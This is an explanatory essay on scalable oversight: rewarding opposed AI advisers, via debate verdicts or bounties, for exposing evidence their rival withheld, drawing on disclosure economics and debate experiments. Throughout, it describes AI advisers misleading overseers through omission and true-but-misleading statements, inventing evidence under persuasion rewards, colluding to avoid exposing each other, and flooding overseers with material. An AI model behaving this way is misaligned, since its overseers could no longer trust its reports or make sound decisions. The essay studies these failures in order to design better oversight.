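# Rewarding AI Advisers for Exposing Evidence Their Opponents Left Out

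## The problem of evidence left out by an AI adviser

An AI adviser gathers evidence and presents it to an overseer, a person or weaker AI model that has to make a decision. The overseer relies on the adviser because going through all the evidence directly would take too long or need expertise the overseer lacks. If the adviser is rewarded for favouring one side, it has a reason to show the evidence that helps that side and leave out the rest. An omission is evidence that was available to the adviser but that it did not show the overseer.

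A possible remedy is to use two advisers on opposite sides and give each an exposure reward, which is a payment or training reward for revealing relevant evidence that the other withheld. The idea belongs to research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. One weakness is that an adviser can also earn the reward by inventing omissions if nobody checks its claims.

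### Misleading with true statements

An AI adviser can leave an overseer with a false belief without saying anything false. Psychologists call this paltering when humans do it. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression" and distinguishes it from lying by omission, where the speaker just fails to mention something. The adviser considered here usually does both by reporting the good results and omitting the bad one, and the overseer takes the good results for the whole record.

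Economists study the omission of evidence as selective disclosure. In the model of *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), biased senders hold evidence that a decision maker can verify, so they "cannot lie but can conceal". Each sender discloses every signal that is favourable enough and hides the rest. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, treats accurate quotations taken out of context as a separate category from fabrication and omission.

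Language models can be led to accept a rumour using only true statements. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, built a system that picked truthful material about six news events and arranged it into posts that suggested a rumour without stating it. Other models then read the posts and judged whether they supported the rumour. Over 1,090 rumours, twelve of the fourteen models accepted them more than 65% of the time. In one feed, the posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the start of the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo and later reported his death. The reading model concluded that he was the first victim, which no post had established. Careful arrangement mattered a good deal. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full procedure won acceptance 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a single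 model working from one prompt. Acceptance stayed above 50% even when five readers took a majority vote or a judge model reviewed their reports. None of these readers had an opposing adviser to point out the gap, so the study is only an analogy for opposed advisers and does not test whether rewarding them for exposing omissions would help.

Models also mislead in this way without instructions to do so. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, had AI agents arrange staffing in a simulated company, where some agents learned from private messages that their employee avoided a particular colleague. Of 135 agents that acted on this preference, 107 either made false claims about task fit or logistics, or cited a true consideration as if it were their actual reason. (The count lumps lies together with misleading truths, so it cannot show how many agents stayed within the truth.)

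The assumption that an adviser will say only true things is a strong one. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to play prosecutor in historical London criminal trials. Each model had a fixed set of evidence to choose from and earned reward almost entirely for moving a juror model towards conviction. Against a juror that started out sceptical, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The experiment had no defence counsel, so again it bears on opposed advisers only by analogy, but it suggests that advisers rewarded for persuasion may invent evidence as well as omit it. Omission becomes the main danger only once the overseer can check that whatever evidence an adviser shows is real. The human debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) met that condition with software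 that highlighted verbatim quotations from the source text, so the judge knew they were real.

### Why the overseer may not notice

Authentication doesn't help when the overseer has never heard of a document. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes a real case involving Arconic, which made the cladding panels that fed the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested the panels for Arconic in two forms. Riveted panels appeared to earn a Class B fire rating (Test 5A). Panels folded into cassettes and hung on rails burned so fiercely that the laboratory stopped the test after 850 seconds (Test 5B). In 2007 Arconic sent Test 5A to the British Board of Agrément, a certification body, and called it "the fire reaction certificate for our product Reynobond PE". It withheld Test 5B. The certifier did not know that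 a cassette test existed, and in January 2008 it issued a certificate that covered both forms without distinguishing between them.

The case is an imperfect human analogy. The inquiry concluded that Test 5A was itself probably unrepresentative of how the riveted panels would be used, so the disclosed evidence was flawed too. The certifier had the laboratory's classification report, which stated that the rating applied only to the riveted form, but nobody there followed this up. Arconic's contract already obliged it to disclose any available test data, but it did not disclose Test 5B.

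People generally seem poor at asking what information they are missing. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, a preregistered study with 1,261 participants, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave some participants only about half the information on a hypothetical scenario. Those participants tended to assume that they had enough.

AI overseers have a related weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could find errors in clinical notes when they also had the transcript of the consultation. The researchers paired each flawed note with a sound one and measured how often the judge scored the flawed note lower, so guessing would score 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the score was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was something added or altered, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was something missing. The paper attributes this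 difference to omissions leaving no text to point at. Consistent with this, models in *AbsenceBench* (2025) detected deleted text much better when placeholders marked the deletions. Models also did worse when there were fewer deletions, so an overseer may find it especially hard to catch an adviser that hides only one thing.

Fox and colleagues partly restored detection by listing every fact that the transcript established and checking each one against the note. An overseer without the transcript cannot write that list, but a rival adviser with access to the evidence can, or can at least supply the one item that matters. The basic case for involving a rival is that the overseer can then check whether a particular document exists and whether the other side showed it, which is much easier than the hopeless task of working out whether anything is missing.

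### An example: approving a product

Suppose an overseer has to approve or reject a product. Approving a safe product is worth +10, approving an unsafe one costs 30, and rejection is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the product is safe, approval has an expected value of

10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30,

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.75.

Adviser A earns a reward if the product is approved. It shows the overseer two good test results, which bring the probability of safety to 0.9, but withholds a third result, a failed stress test. Adviser B argues for rejection, knows about the stress test, and may reveal it.

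The effect of the stress test is easiest to work out in odds, meaning the probability that the product is safe divided by the probability that it is unsafe. A probability of 0.9 gives odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9. To account for new evidence, the overseer multiplies the odds by the probability of that evidence if the product is safe, divided by its probability if the product is unsafe. This failure is six times as likely if the product is unsafe, so the overseer multiplies by 1/6, and the odds fall from 9 to 1.5. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. This is below 0.75, so the decision changes.

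| What the overseer has seen | Odds of safety | Probability of safety | Expected value of approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good tests | 9 | 0.9 | +6 | Approve |
| Two good tests and the failed stress test | 1.5 | 0.6 | −6 | Reject |

This calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the factor of six already takes the two good results into account. If the three tests measure overlapping things, the overseer cannot simply multiply their separate factors together. The second is that the overseer who arrives at 0.9 infers nothing from A's silence. An overseer who knew that manufacturers always run a stress test, but saw no result from one, would already be suspicious.

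The example also shows how to measure an omission's importance. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, so a withheld result changes this decision only if it is more than three times as likely with an unsafe product as with a safe one. Withholding the stress test is a material omission, meaning one that meets a scheme's stated criterion for importance, such as changing the overseer's decision.

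### Debate and the three rewards

The best-studied arrangement of opposed advisers is AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for humans to judge directly. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a judge weaker than the debaters decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so one side gains only what the other loses. In their example, a debater points out a fact that its opponent left out. Asked where to go on vacation, one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second can answer that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. They also insisted that any evidence a debater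 reveals must be impossible to fake.

In this kind of debate, the reward for exposing an omission is winning the verdict. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described a version that ties the reward to the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75% sure of one answer, its debater gets a small positive reward and the opponent a small negative one. Under this rule, Adviser B would reveal the stress test because it lowers the overseer's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6. But the rule rewards anything that sways the judge, whether or not it is evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. Each side opened with preselected facts in its favour. When the researchers rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a bias, for instance with jargon or padding,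 verdicts shifted 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. They had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so arbitrary rhetoric might have a smaller effect, but the result is direct evidence of how human judges behave in debates.

A bounty is a separate payment for each claimed omission that the overseer upholds, whoever wins the dispute. Adviser B would collect it for the stress test even if other evidence persuaded the overseer to approve the product. This gives an adviser a reason to keep looking for omissions when its side is losing. However, it can also break the zero-sum structure, which tempts the advisers to collude. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this temptation as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". With a bounty, the advisers could instead collude by each leaving out minor evidence so that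 the other can find it and collect the payment. Charging every bounty to the adviser that made the omission would restore the zero-sum game.

The remaining way for an adviser to win is cross-examination, in which it questions its opponent and can show the answers to the overseer. In *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues let debaters question copies of their opponent from an earlier point in the argument. They wanted to stop dishonest debaters from shifting the meaning of their claims, and had also seen them combine individually true claims in a misleading way. The same method would let B ask whether A knows of any other test. If A says yes, this leads to the stress test, and if A says no, its answer contradicts the report B has. This extends the original work, which used human debaters and physics puzzles. B's reward still comes from the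 verdict, but B wins by using what A's answers reveal.

### How advisers can abuse the reward

All of these rewards are for successful accusations, and an unjustified accusation can succeed. Adviser B might claim that A hid a corrosion test that nobody ran, that appears on page 12 of A's submission, or that concerns the packaging. An omission is spurious if the evidence said to be missing does not exist, the other adviser disclosed it, or it has no bearing on the decision.

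Overclaiming relevance is harder to spot, since the omission is real. Suppose A also left out a mildly disappointing result that is twice as likely if the product is unsafe, and B presents it as reason enough to reject the product. On its own, the result would lower the odds that the product is safe from 9 to 4.5, a probability of about 0.82, and the overseer should still approve.

Flooding means submitting more material than the overseer can check. B could file two hundred objections and hope that the overseer wrongly accepts a few. Adviser A can flood too. If the rules punish it only for withholding evidence, it can bury the failed stress test in ten thousand pages and truthfully say that it disclosed everything.

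Designers already instruct models to avoid some of this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) prompts the critic, the model that objects to another model's solution, to raise the single error that changes the outcome and avoid minor issues. Such instructions are a weak defence when the model is rewarded for ignoring them.

### How much direct evidence exists

Four searches of preprints dated up to November 2026 found no system trained with a reward for exposing omitted evidence. The searches did not cover the wider web, so a company may have built one and described it elsewhere, or not described it at all.

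The closest trained system among those preprints is the one in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which uses reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Its critic is rewarded according to its share of the judges' votes, with no extra reward for finding withheld evidence. *PROVE* (2026) instead trains the agents that receive evidence and decide whether to accept or reject. An agent that has not received the full log loses a point if it accepts and gets zero if it rejects. This teaches a useful suspicion of missing evidence, but only where the agent can tell that the full log is missing, which the certifier in the cladding case could not.

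The closest thing to direct evidence comes from debates in which the debaters have read a long passage and choose which parts to quote to a judge who cannot see it. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate can beat a single adviser in such experiments, but its advantage weakens once the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the gain comes from bringing out hidden evidence. This result bears directly on verdict rewards but applies to bounties only by analogy, because the debaters received no separate reward for the evidence they exposed.

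Even for debate, most experiments report how often the judge was right, not whether advisers scored higher by being honest. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measured the score an adviser earns when it argues for the true answer minus the score it earns when it argues for the false one. If the judge would believe the truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and the untruthful one with probability 0.6, the gap on a logarithmic scale is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Debate produced a larger gap than the single-adviser arrangements in the study. The experiment was small, with 100 school arithmetic questions and one judge model. The advisers' advantage over the judge was at most a calculator and greater ability, and they had no private evidence to withhold.

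## Deciding whether opposition alone brings out the evidence

An adviser rewarded only for winning already has some reason to reveal what its opponent left out. Where that reason is strong enough, a bounty brings out no new evidence and still encourages abuse. So before offering a bounty, the designer should work out when the wish to win is not enough. Economists have studied the question since the 1980s, mostly with firms, lobbyists and litigants in mind, so their results apply to AI advisers only by analogy.

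### The argument for full disclosure

An overseer can sometimes get the evidence without an opposing adviser. Suppose it knows that Adviser A ran a stress test and could prove the result. If A stays silent, the overseer assumes roughly the average of the results A might want to hide. A therefore does better to show any result above that average. Knowing this, the overseer assumes a worse result when A is silent, so A does better to show the best of the remaining results too. This continues until the overseer takes silence to mean the worst possible result. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want.

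Few overseers know enough for unravelling to work. It stops if A might have no result to show, since A's silence could then be innocent, and it never starts if the overseer hasn't heard of stress tests.

Opposition asks less of the overseer. Suppose both advisers hold the same complete file.

1. The advisers have shown part of the file, and the overseer is about to approve a product that it would reject if it read the rest.
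2. B prefers rejection and holds the rest of the file.
3. B can show it for free, and the overseer can confirm that it is real.
4. B therefore shows it. If the overseer were about to reject a product that the full file supports, A would do the same.
5. So the overseer ends up making the decision that it would have made with the full file.

The overseer only has to read what the advisers present. It doesn't have to guess what they left out or know why. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition isn't generally enough when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but that strongly opposed interests can reduce or remove the need for sophistication.

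*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) models a related case, in which advisers choose which tests to commission and the decision maker sees every test and its result. Ravindran and Cui prove that, for most preferences that make the game zero-sum, the decision maker learns the truth in every equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which no adviser would gain by changing only their own.

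In the product example, suppose the product has a 0.6 probability of being safe and the overseer approves at 0.75 or above. If B commissions nothing, A can choose a test that the product always passes if it is safe and passes half the time if it is unsafe. A pass raises the probability of safety to exactly 0.75, which is enough for approval. A therefore wins approval 80% of the time, although the product is safe only 60% of the time.

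B can respond with a test that gives a clear pass to one in ten safe products and an inconclusive result to everything else. An inconclusive result lowers the overseer's probability that a product is safe from 0.75 to about 0.73, so the overseer rejects everything except the clear passes, and approval falls to 6%. A would then prefer to commission a conclusive test, which gives 60% approval.

Either adviser can secure the payoff it would get from the full truth by revealing the truth. Since the game is zero-sum, neither can get more than that in equilibrium. Ravindran and Cui show that if any doubt that matters to the advisers remains, one of them can find a test extreme enough to get more than its full-truth payoff, so no equilibrium can leave such doubt.

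This guarantees a correct decision, but not a complete record. In one of their examples, an oil lobbyist and an environmental lobbyist commission reports on whether the threat from climate change is low, medium or high. If the politician would pass the same strong law for a medium or a high threat, the lobbyists may leave her unable to tell the two apart, but they never withhold anything that could change her choice. A verdict reward therefore brings out material omissions if "material" means that they would change the decision, and it may leave other omissions hidden.

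The result also depends on the senders having a wide choice of tests. Ravindran and Cui find that when the choice is very limited, opposition can even reduce what the decision maker learns. The result still holds, though, if each sender has just one suitable test but can repeat it as often as it likes. Because the senders design tests rather than withhold results, the model supports the general case for opposition but does not address omission directly.

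For evidence that has already been found, the argument assumes that both advisers have it, that the overseer can verify it, and that neither adviser loses anything by showing it. It also assumes that the overseer can read everything it receives, which would be false if an adviser flooded it with material. Real schemes will violate some of these assumptions, and the consequences depend heavily on which ones.

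### Evidence that only one adviser may hold

Suppose first that the advisers have separate evidence. A may have a stress test and B a field report, and the overseer can't be sure that either has anything. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* shows that if disclosure is free, adding B doesn't change how much A reveals. Whatever B reveals, A wants its own message to leave the overseer with the most favourable belief possible. The overseer still gains, because it hears B's evidence as well as A's.

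If both advisers draw on the same evidence but either might have missed it, opposition can make each less forthcoming. For example, suppose there is one test, whose result would put the probability of safety at 0.2, 0.45 or 0.85, each equally likely. Each adviser has an 80% chance of having seen the result, independently of the other. Adviser A earns more the higher the overseer's final probability of safety, and adviser B earns more the lower it is.

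Without B, A hides only the result of 0.2. If A shows nothing, the overseer allows that A may know nothing and estimates about 0.33. A therefore shows a result of 0.45, because it is higher than that estimate.

Now add B, who would hide the 0.85. When both advisers are silent, the overseer has to consider that A may never have seen the result and B may be hiding good news. That possibility raises the overseer's estimate after silence to 0.5, so A now hides the 0.45 as well. B will show it if B has seen it, but otherwise the overseer won't learn of it. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* proves the general version for a continuous range of results: each opposed sender discloses strictly less than it would alone, and some decision makers would do better listening to just one of them.

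A bounty doesn't help when B never saw the omitted result, because B can't expose it. The better remedy is to give both advisers the same file and tell the overseer that they have it. Neither adviser can then hide a result and claim not to have known about it.

Unequal access to evidence can also affect what an adviser proposes. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018), in *Disclosure and Choice*, modelled an agent that picks a project and cares about what an observer expects it to deliver. If the agent can show good outcomes and hide bad ones, it prefers projects that are too risky. A challenger who wants to lower the observer's expectations can correct this, but only when the agent and challenger have equal access to the outcome. If the agent has better access, its choices stay too risky, and if the challenger has better access, they become too cautious. An AI adviser whose rival can see all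 its failures might therefore recommend overly safe options to give the rival less to expose.

### Costs of showing and costs of hiding

The assumption of free disclosure is easy to break by accident. A word limit, a charge for each exhibit, and a penalty meant to discourage weak objections all give advisers a reason not to show evidence.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* finds that under such a cost, an adviser discloses less when its rival discloses more, even if the two are opposed. In its main numerical example, the decision maker starts with a belief of 0.5, and a piece of evidence would move that belief to 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1. Each adviser has an 80% chance of holding a separate piece of evidence, and showing it costs 0.36, on a scale where moving the belief from 0 to 1 is worth 1.

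Suppose A holds a result of 0.7. If A is the only adviser and stays silent, the overseer's belief is about 0.31, so showing the result gains A about 0.39, which is more than A gives up by showing it. Now suppose B is also present and discloses as freely as it would alone. A knows that its side is probably right, so it expects B's message or silence to move the overseer part of the way towards 0.7 anyway. A therefore expects the overseer's belief to average about 0.38 if A stays silent. Showing the result now gains A only 0.32, so A withholds it. B reasons in the same way about its own middling evidence.

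In the resulting equilibrium, each sender shows only its best result. The decision maker's expected loss (the squared error of its estimate) is 0.19, compared with 0.1864 with one sender. The difference is tiny, and a second sender would help under other parameters, but the example shows that adding an opponent can hurt. Raising the cost to 0.38 allows an equilibrium in which the decision maker does as well as with one sender, so a designer can't assume that a slightly lower cost is always better.

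Costs of hiding evidence have the opposite effect. With them, each adviser discloses more when the other does, and the decision maker always benefits from an additional adviser. A regulator's fine is a typical cost of this kind. In 2015 the US road-safety agency fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over eleven years.

This affects who should pay the bounty. If the designer pays it, B has a reason to reveal what A hid, but A has about as much reason to hide it as before. Charging the bounty to A would give A less reason to hide evidence. The economic model applies a fixed cost to every concealment, whereas A would pay only when B caught one, so the strength of the effect would depend on how often B did. Still, the model suggests that charging A would help, which is a second reason to do it, besides keeping the game zero-sum.

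### Claims the overseer cannot verify

If advisers can lie, B can answer a real omission by A with a false accusation. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) studied sources that all know the truth and can misreport it, at a loss to themselves that grows with the size of the misreport. A second source with the opposite bias restrains the first by challenging it, but also adds its own distortions.

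In their model, the second source helps the receiver once its cost of misreporting is high enough. As that cost rises, the mistakes the second source causes disappear, but it still restrains the first source. Adding the second source also helps if both sources face the same costs and have equal and opposite biases. These comparisons depend on how the receiver interprets unexpected reports, because each arrangement has many possible equilibria. A very sceptical receiver can get nearly the whole truth from one source and do worse with two.

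A bounty makes this result harder to rely on because it raises what B can gain from a successful accusation, true or false, so B must also have more to lose by lying. A designer who can't check claims of omission is better off leaving out the bounty and relying on the verdict, since the bounty would mostly lead B to make more convincing accusations.

### Paying for the search

The full-disclosure argument assumes that both advisers already have the evidence. Often someone has to find it first, which uses computing time that an adviser might otherwise spend polishing its speech. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explained why an organisation might hire two partisans instead of one neutral investigator when it can base pay only on the decision reached.

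As a simplified example, suppose one search may turn up evidence for approving the product, and a separate search may turn up evidence for rejecting it. Each search costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.4. If the searches find both kinds of evidence, or neither, the overseer postpones the decision.

A neutral investigator can earn a fee only when the overseer doesn't postpone. One search leads to that outcome 40% of the time. Two searches lead to it 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, because a second success cancels the first. The second search therefore adds only 8 percentage points, so the fee must be at least 1/0.08 = 12.5 to make it worth doing. The expected payment is then 0.48 × 12.5 = 6, for two searches that cost 2 in total. Worse, an investigator who finds both kinds of evidence earns nothing unless it hides one of them.

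Two advocates avoid this. Each searches for evidence on its own side and earns a fee when the decision goes its way, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A fee of 1/0.24, or about 4.2, covers the cost of searching, and the expected total payment to both advocates is 2. In a later extension of the theory, the agents search one after the other, so their pay can depend on what earlier searches found. This reduces the excess pay that agents receive under some arrangements, but it either slows the decision or leads them to collect less information.

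The results so far concern payment based on the decision. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that pay for the information itself, as a bounty does. It also finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially under advocacy. This gives some support to attaching bounties to opposed advisers instead of hiring a neutral auditor to look for omissions, though a human expert working for a fee is only loosely comparable to a language model in training.

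### Where a bounty adds to the verdict reward

The reasons for a bounty fit into one inequality. Let *W* be the reward for winning, *d* the amount by which an omission would raise B's chance of winning once revealed, and *q* the chance that a search finds it. Let *k* be the cost of searching and showing the result, and *b* the bounty. If the overseer upholds every true claim, B searches when

*q*(*dW* + *b*) > *k*.

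Without a bounty, this condition becomes *qdW* > *k*. A bounty changes B's behaviour only when the search meets the condition with the bounty but not without it.

Suppose *W* is 10 and *k* is 1. If B already has the failed stress test and showing it turns a certain loss into a certain win, *q* and *d* are both 1 and B gains 10 for a cost of 1, so B would show it without a bounty. If B instead has to search A's records with a 5% chance of finding something decisive, the search is worth only 0.5 to B, which is less than it costs, so B won't do it. A bounty above 10 makes the search worthwhile.

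So long searches with poor odds are the best candidate. Another is evidence that matters only in combination. Take the overseer at 0.9 in the product example, with odds of safety of 9, and suppose A withheld two results, each 2.5 times as likely if the product is unsafe. Either one alone cuts the odds to 3.6 and the overseer still approves. Together they cut the odds to 1.44 and the overseer rejects. If B finds one and doubts that it will find the other, a reward that depends only on winning gives it little reason to continue. (Paying by the judge's confidence helps here, because each result then earns something.)

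The overseer may also need the evidence for more than the verdict, such as to write a warning label or decide how far to trust A next time. The politician advised by the lobbyists made the right choice without learning how serious the threat was. An overseer who needs the fuller record has to reward advisers separately for providing it, since advisers who care only about the decision have no reason to do so.

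A bounty adds little when both advisers can read the same file and the decision is close, because adviser B will reveal the important omissions anyway. It also adds little when B can't get the missing evidence, and it is dangerous when nobody can check whether the omission is real. The sensible default is to start with the verdict reward, see what evidence it fails to bring out, and add a bounty for that.

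### An experiment with mostly hidden images

The models above assume advisers and overseers who reason perfectly. Irving and colleagues tested opposition with an imperfect overseer in the original image experiment, part of their 2018 paper on debate. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two agents who could see the whole digit took turns revealing pixels to it. With four pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy to 85.2%, from 48.2% with random pixels. They compared debate with nothing else, so the gain might have come from having any capable agent choose the pixels.

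A 2026 version adds the missing comparison with a lone adviser. It divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four. The first adviser commits to one of ten classes, such as the digit 7. When alone, it then picks all four cells, while in debate a rival picks two of them to undermine the claim. The experiment uses images of digits, clothing and photographs, each in its original form and in a "whitened" form that removes the simpler statistical differences between classes. A program searches for the advisers' best moves against the judge, so the advisers are not trained models.

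The setting meets most of the assumptions of the full-disclosure argument. Both sides see the whole image, neither can fake a cell, and cells can be shown without penalty up to the limit of four. The results are direct evidence about verdict rewards in a toy setting, but the setting doesn't include a bounty.

In one set of runs, the researchers trained the judge on randomly chosen cells and then froze it. They varied how the agents selected cells, from picking at random to picking the best available. The important baseline is an ensemble, which averages the frozen judge's output over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells and so requires no selection. The table gives the percentage of images each method classified correctly when the agents picked the best available cells.

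| Images | One random set of cells | Ensemble | Lone adviser | Debate, four turns | Classifier with the full image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6 | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 99.2 |
| Digits, whitened | 58.0 | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 99.7 |
| Clothing | 66.7 | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 | 90.5 |
| Clothing, whitened | 55.6 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 | 97.0 |
| Photographs | 39.3 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 70.9 |
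| Photographs, whitened | 31.0 | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 69.6 |

A lone adviser that selects at random does as well as the ensemble. As it selects harder, its accuracy falls by between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points, because it finds unusual sets of cells that make the judge confident in the wrong class. Debate has an advantage over the lone adviser because its accuracy stays roughly flat. But even at the best strength for each set of images, with both advisers equally strong, debate's lead over the ensemble is at most 2.9 points, and it is under one point on four of the six sets.

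An agent that chose cells to help the judge could bring it within about two points of the full-image classifier on every set. So four cells can carry nearly all the information the judge needs, but the debaters mostly failed to bring it out. The most likely explanation is that the rival helps by keeping the first adviser away from misleading cells but does little to reveal better ones.

The comparison with the ensemble is somewhat unfair to debate, because random parts of a picture usually indicate the right class. An overseer with a ten-thousand-page file can't rely on averaging random extracts, since random lines from it usually indicate nothing.

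Strengthening only the rival made the first adviser's claims slightly more accurate on most sets, but it made the judge, who saw only the cells, worse at naming the class from them. The rival chose cells to lower the judge's confidence in the claim, and such cells may give little information about what the image shows.

### Judges that know how the game works

A frozen judge treats cells as if they were chosen at random, even though two interested parties picked them. In other runs, the judge trained on the plays that each procedure produced, so it could learn to allow for the selection, and most of debate's advantage disappeared. When the judge could also see which class the first adviser had claimed, it reached 94.4% on digits with a lone adviser and 93.3% to 94.1% with two-turn debate. On whitened clothing, the best debate led the lone adviser by 0.8 points. Four-turn debate did clearly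 worse than two-turn debate on both, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

The trained judge had learned mostly to accept the first adviser's claims. This worked because the judge still marked down the false claims it could catch, which made false claims risky for the adviser. An overseer that understands how its adviser selects evidence may therefore need an opponent much less, which is close to what Milgrom and Roberts found for sophisticated decision makers. However, these judges were small networks trained with the right answers available, and a human overseer deciding whether to approve a new product has no such training set.

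The judge's training task also matters. The researchers trained thirteen judges to say whether the first adviser's claim was correct, instead of naming the class themselves. Ten of these judges led the adviser to pick the correct class only about 10% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The judges' training scores improved throughout, so the failure was not visible in those scores.

### Three ways to score the rival

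The trained-judge runs also compared three rules for the rival. Under the attack-only rule, the rival only tries to lower the judge's score for the first adviser's class. Criticism is easy under this rule because the rival never has to defend an answer, and it can leave the judge less confident in a correct claim than it should be.

The name-early rule makes the rival commit to a class right after hearing the first adviser's, before anyone reveals a cell. The first adviser's payoff is the judge's score for its own class minus the score for the rival's. The rule fails when the first adviser is clearly right, because any other answer would lose and so the rival names the same class. The two scores then cancel, so the payoff is zero whichever cells the advisers reveal, and neither has a reason to reveal useful ones.

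Under the name-last rule, the rival must name a class, but only after the judge has seen all four cells, so it can't cancel the game in advance. The first adviser has to reveal cells that make its own class win, and the rival has to reveal cells that help some other class overtake it.

The figures below are percentages for the original digits with two-turn debate. "Claim hidden" means that the judge saw only the cells.

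| Rival's task | Judge's accuracy, claim hidden | First adviser's accuracy, claim hidden | Judge's accuracy, claim visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 92.3 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Name a class early | 58.4 | 93.8 | 94.0 |
| Name a class last | 87.8 | 88.1 | 94.1 |
| No rival | 95.8 | – | 94.4 |

When the claim was hidden, the judge's accuracy under the name-early rule was slightly below the 60.6% that the frozen judge reached on random cells. The first adviser still picked the right class 93.8% of the time, so the advisers could identify the right class but had stopped showing the evidence for it. The name-last rule recovered most of the lost accuracy, and the attack-only rule did better than that. When the judge could see the claim, the choice of rule made little difference.

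The researchers recommend the name-last rule for larger experiments because, they argue, it stops critics from attacking without defending an answer of their own, and doesn't encourage the two sides to agree too soon. They found that the rule avoids the collapse, but not that it beats an attack-only rival. When the overseer is only choosing whether to approve or reject a product, having to defend an answer makes little difference, because an attack on approval is already an argument for rejection. It matters when there are three or more options, because a bounty for each upheld objection then rewards the critic, like the attack-only rival, for damaging one answer without having to defend another.

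## Choosing which omissions earn a reward and how much

The designer's choice of which omissions earn a bounty, and how large a bounty, determines what adviser B looks for. If every missing document earns the same amount, B does best by collecting trivial ones, since most files contain far more of those than important ones.

### What counts as an omission

The designer could require B's claim to meet four conditions: the evidence exists, A had it, A had not already disclosed it in substance, and it is material. The first is a plain question of fact, but the other three depend on definitions that the designer has to write.

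The designer has to define which evidence counts as being in A's possession. If A answers only for documents it has opened, it can avoid penalties by never opening the folder of failed tests. A better definition covers everything in the records that A could search. Sometimes B will find evidence that A could not have reached, such as a complaint in a database that only B can use. That evidence is as useful to the overseer as anything A hid, so the designer may want to reward B for finding it, but shouldn't penalize A, because A withheld nothing.

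A document can also be new to the overseer without containing new information. If A has already reported that the product failed its stress test at 80% of the rated load, the full laboratory report usually adds nothing. To check, the overseer can estimate how much more likely the report's contents would be if the product were unsafe than if it were safe, given everything the advisers have already shown. If the contents are equally likely either way, they don't change the odds that the product is safe, and B should earn nothing.

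Buried evidence is harder to classify. A may have put the failed test on page 4,000 of its submission, where the overseer would never have found it. Patent applicants can similarly bury an important reference in a long list. National Law Review warns that this can leave a patent vulnerable if the examiner doesn't seem to have considered the reference properly, even though the applicant disclosed it. It makes sense to reward B for pointing to page 4,000 if the overseer would otherwise have approved the product, because B has helped the overseer as much as if A had hidden the test altogether.

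### Three tests of materiality

The broadest test of materiality is whether a reasonable overseer would want to see the evidence. It needs no calculation, and it covers evidence that matters for something other than the verdict, such as the wording of a warning label. But the test is vague, so B can argue that a careful overseer would want to see almost anything, and A can't easily tell in advance what it has to disclose.

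A designer could instead require the evidence to move the overseer's belief by some minimum, say five percentage points. The overseer states a probability before and after seeing the evidence, so the shift can be measured. The failed stress test lowers the probability of safety from 0.9 to 0.6, well over the minimum. But beliefs can move for bad reasons. Liu and colleagues shifted human verdicts just by rewriting speeches to exploit biases. This test would therefore give B a reason to present each omission as dramatically as it could.

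The strictest test is whether the omitted evidence would change the overseer's decision. It excludes evidence that wouldn't, which is usually what the overseer wants. However, A can get round the test by withholding several small pieces of bad news. None of them would change the decision alone, but together they would lead to rejection. The overseer therefore has to apply the test to all of A's omissions together as well as to each one.

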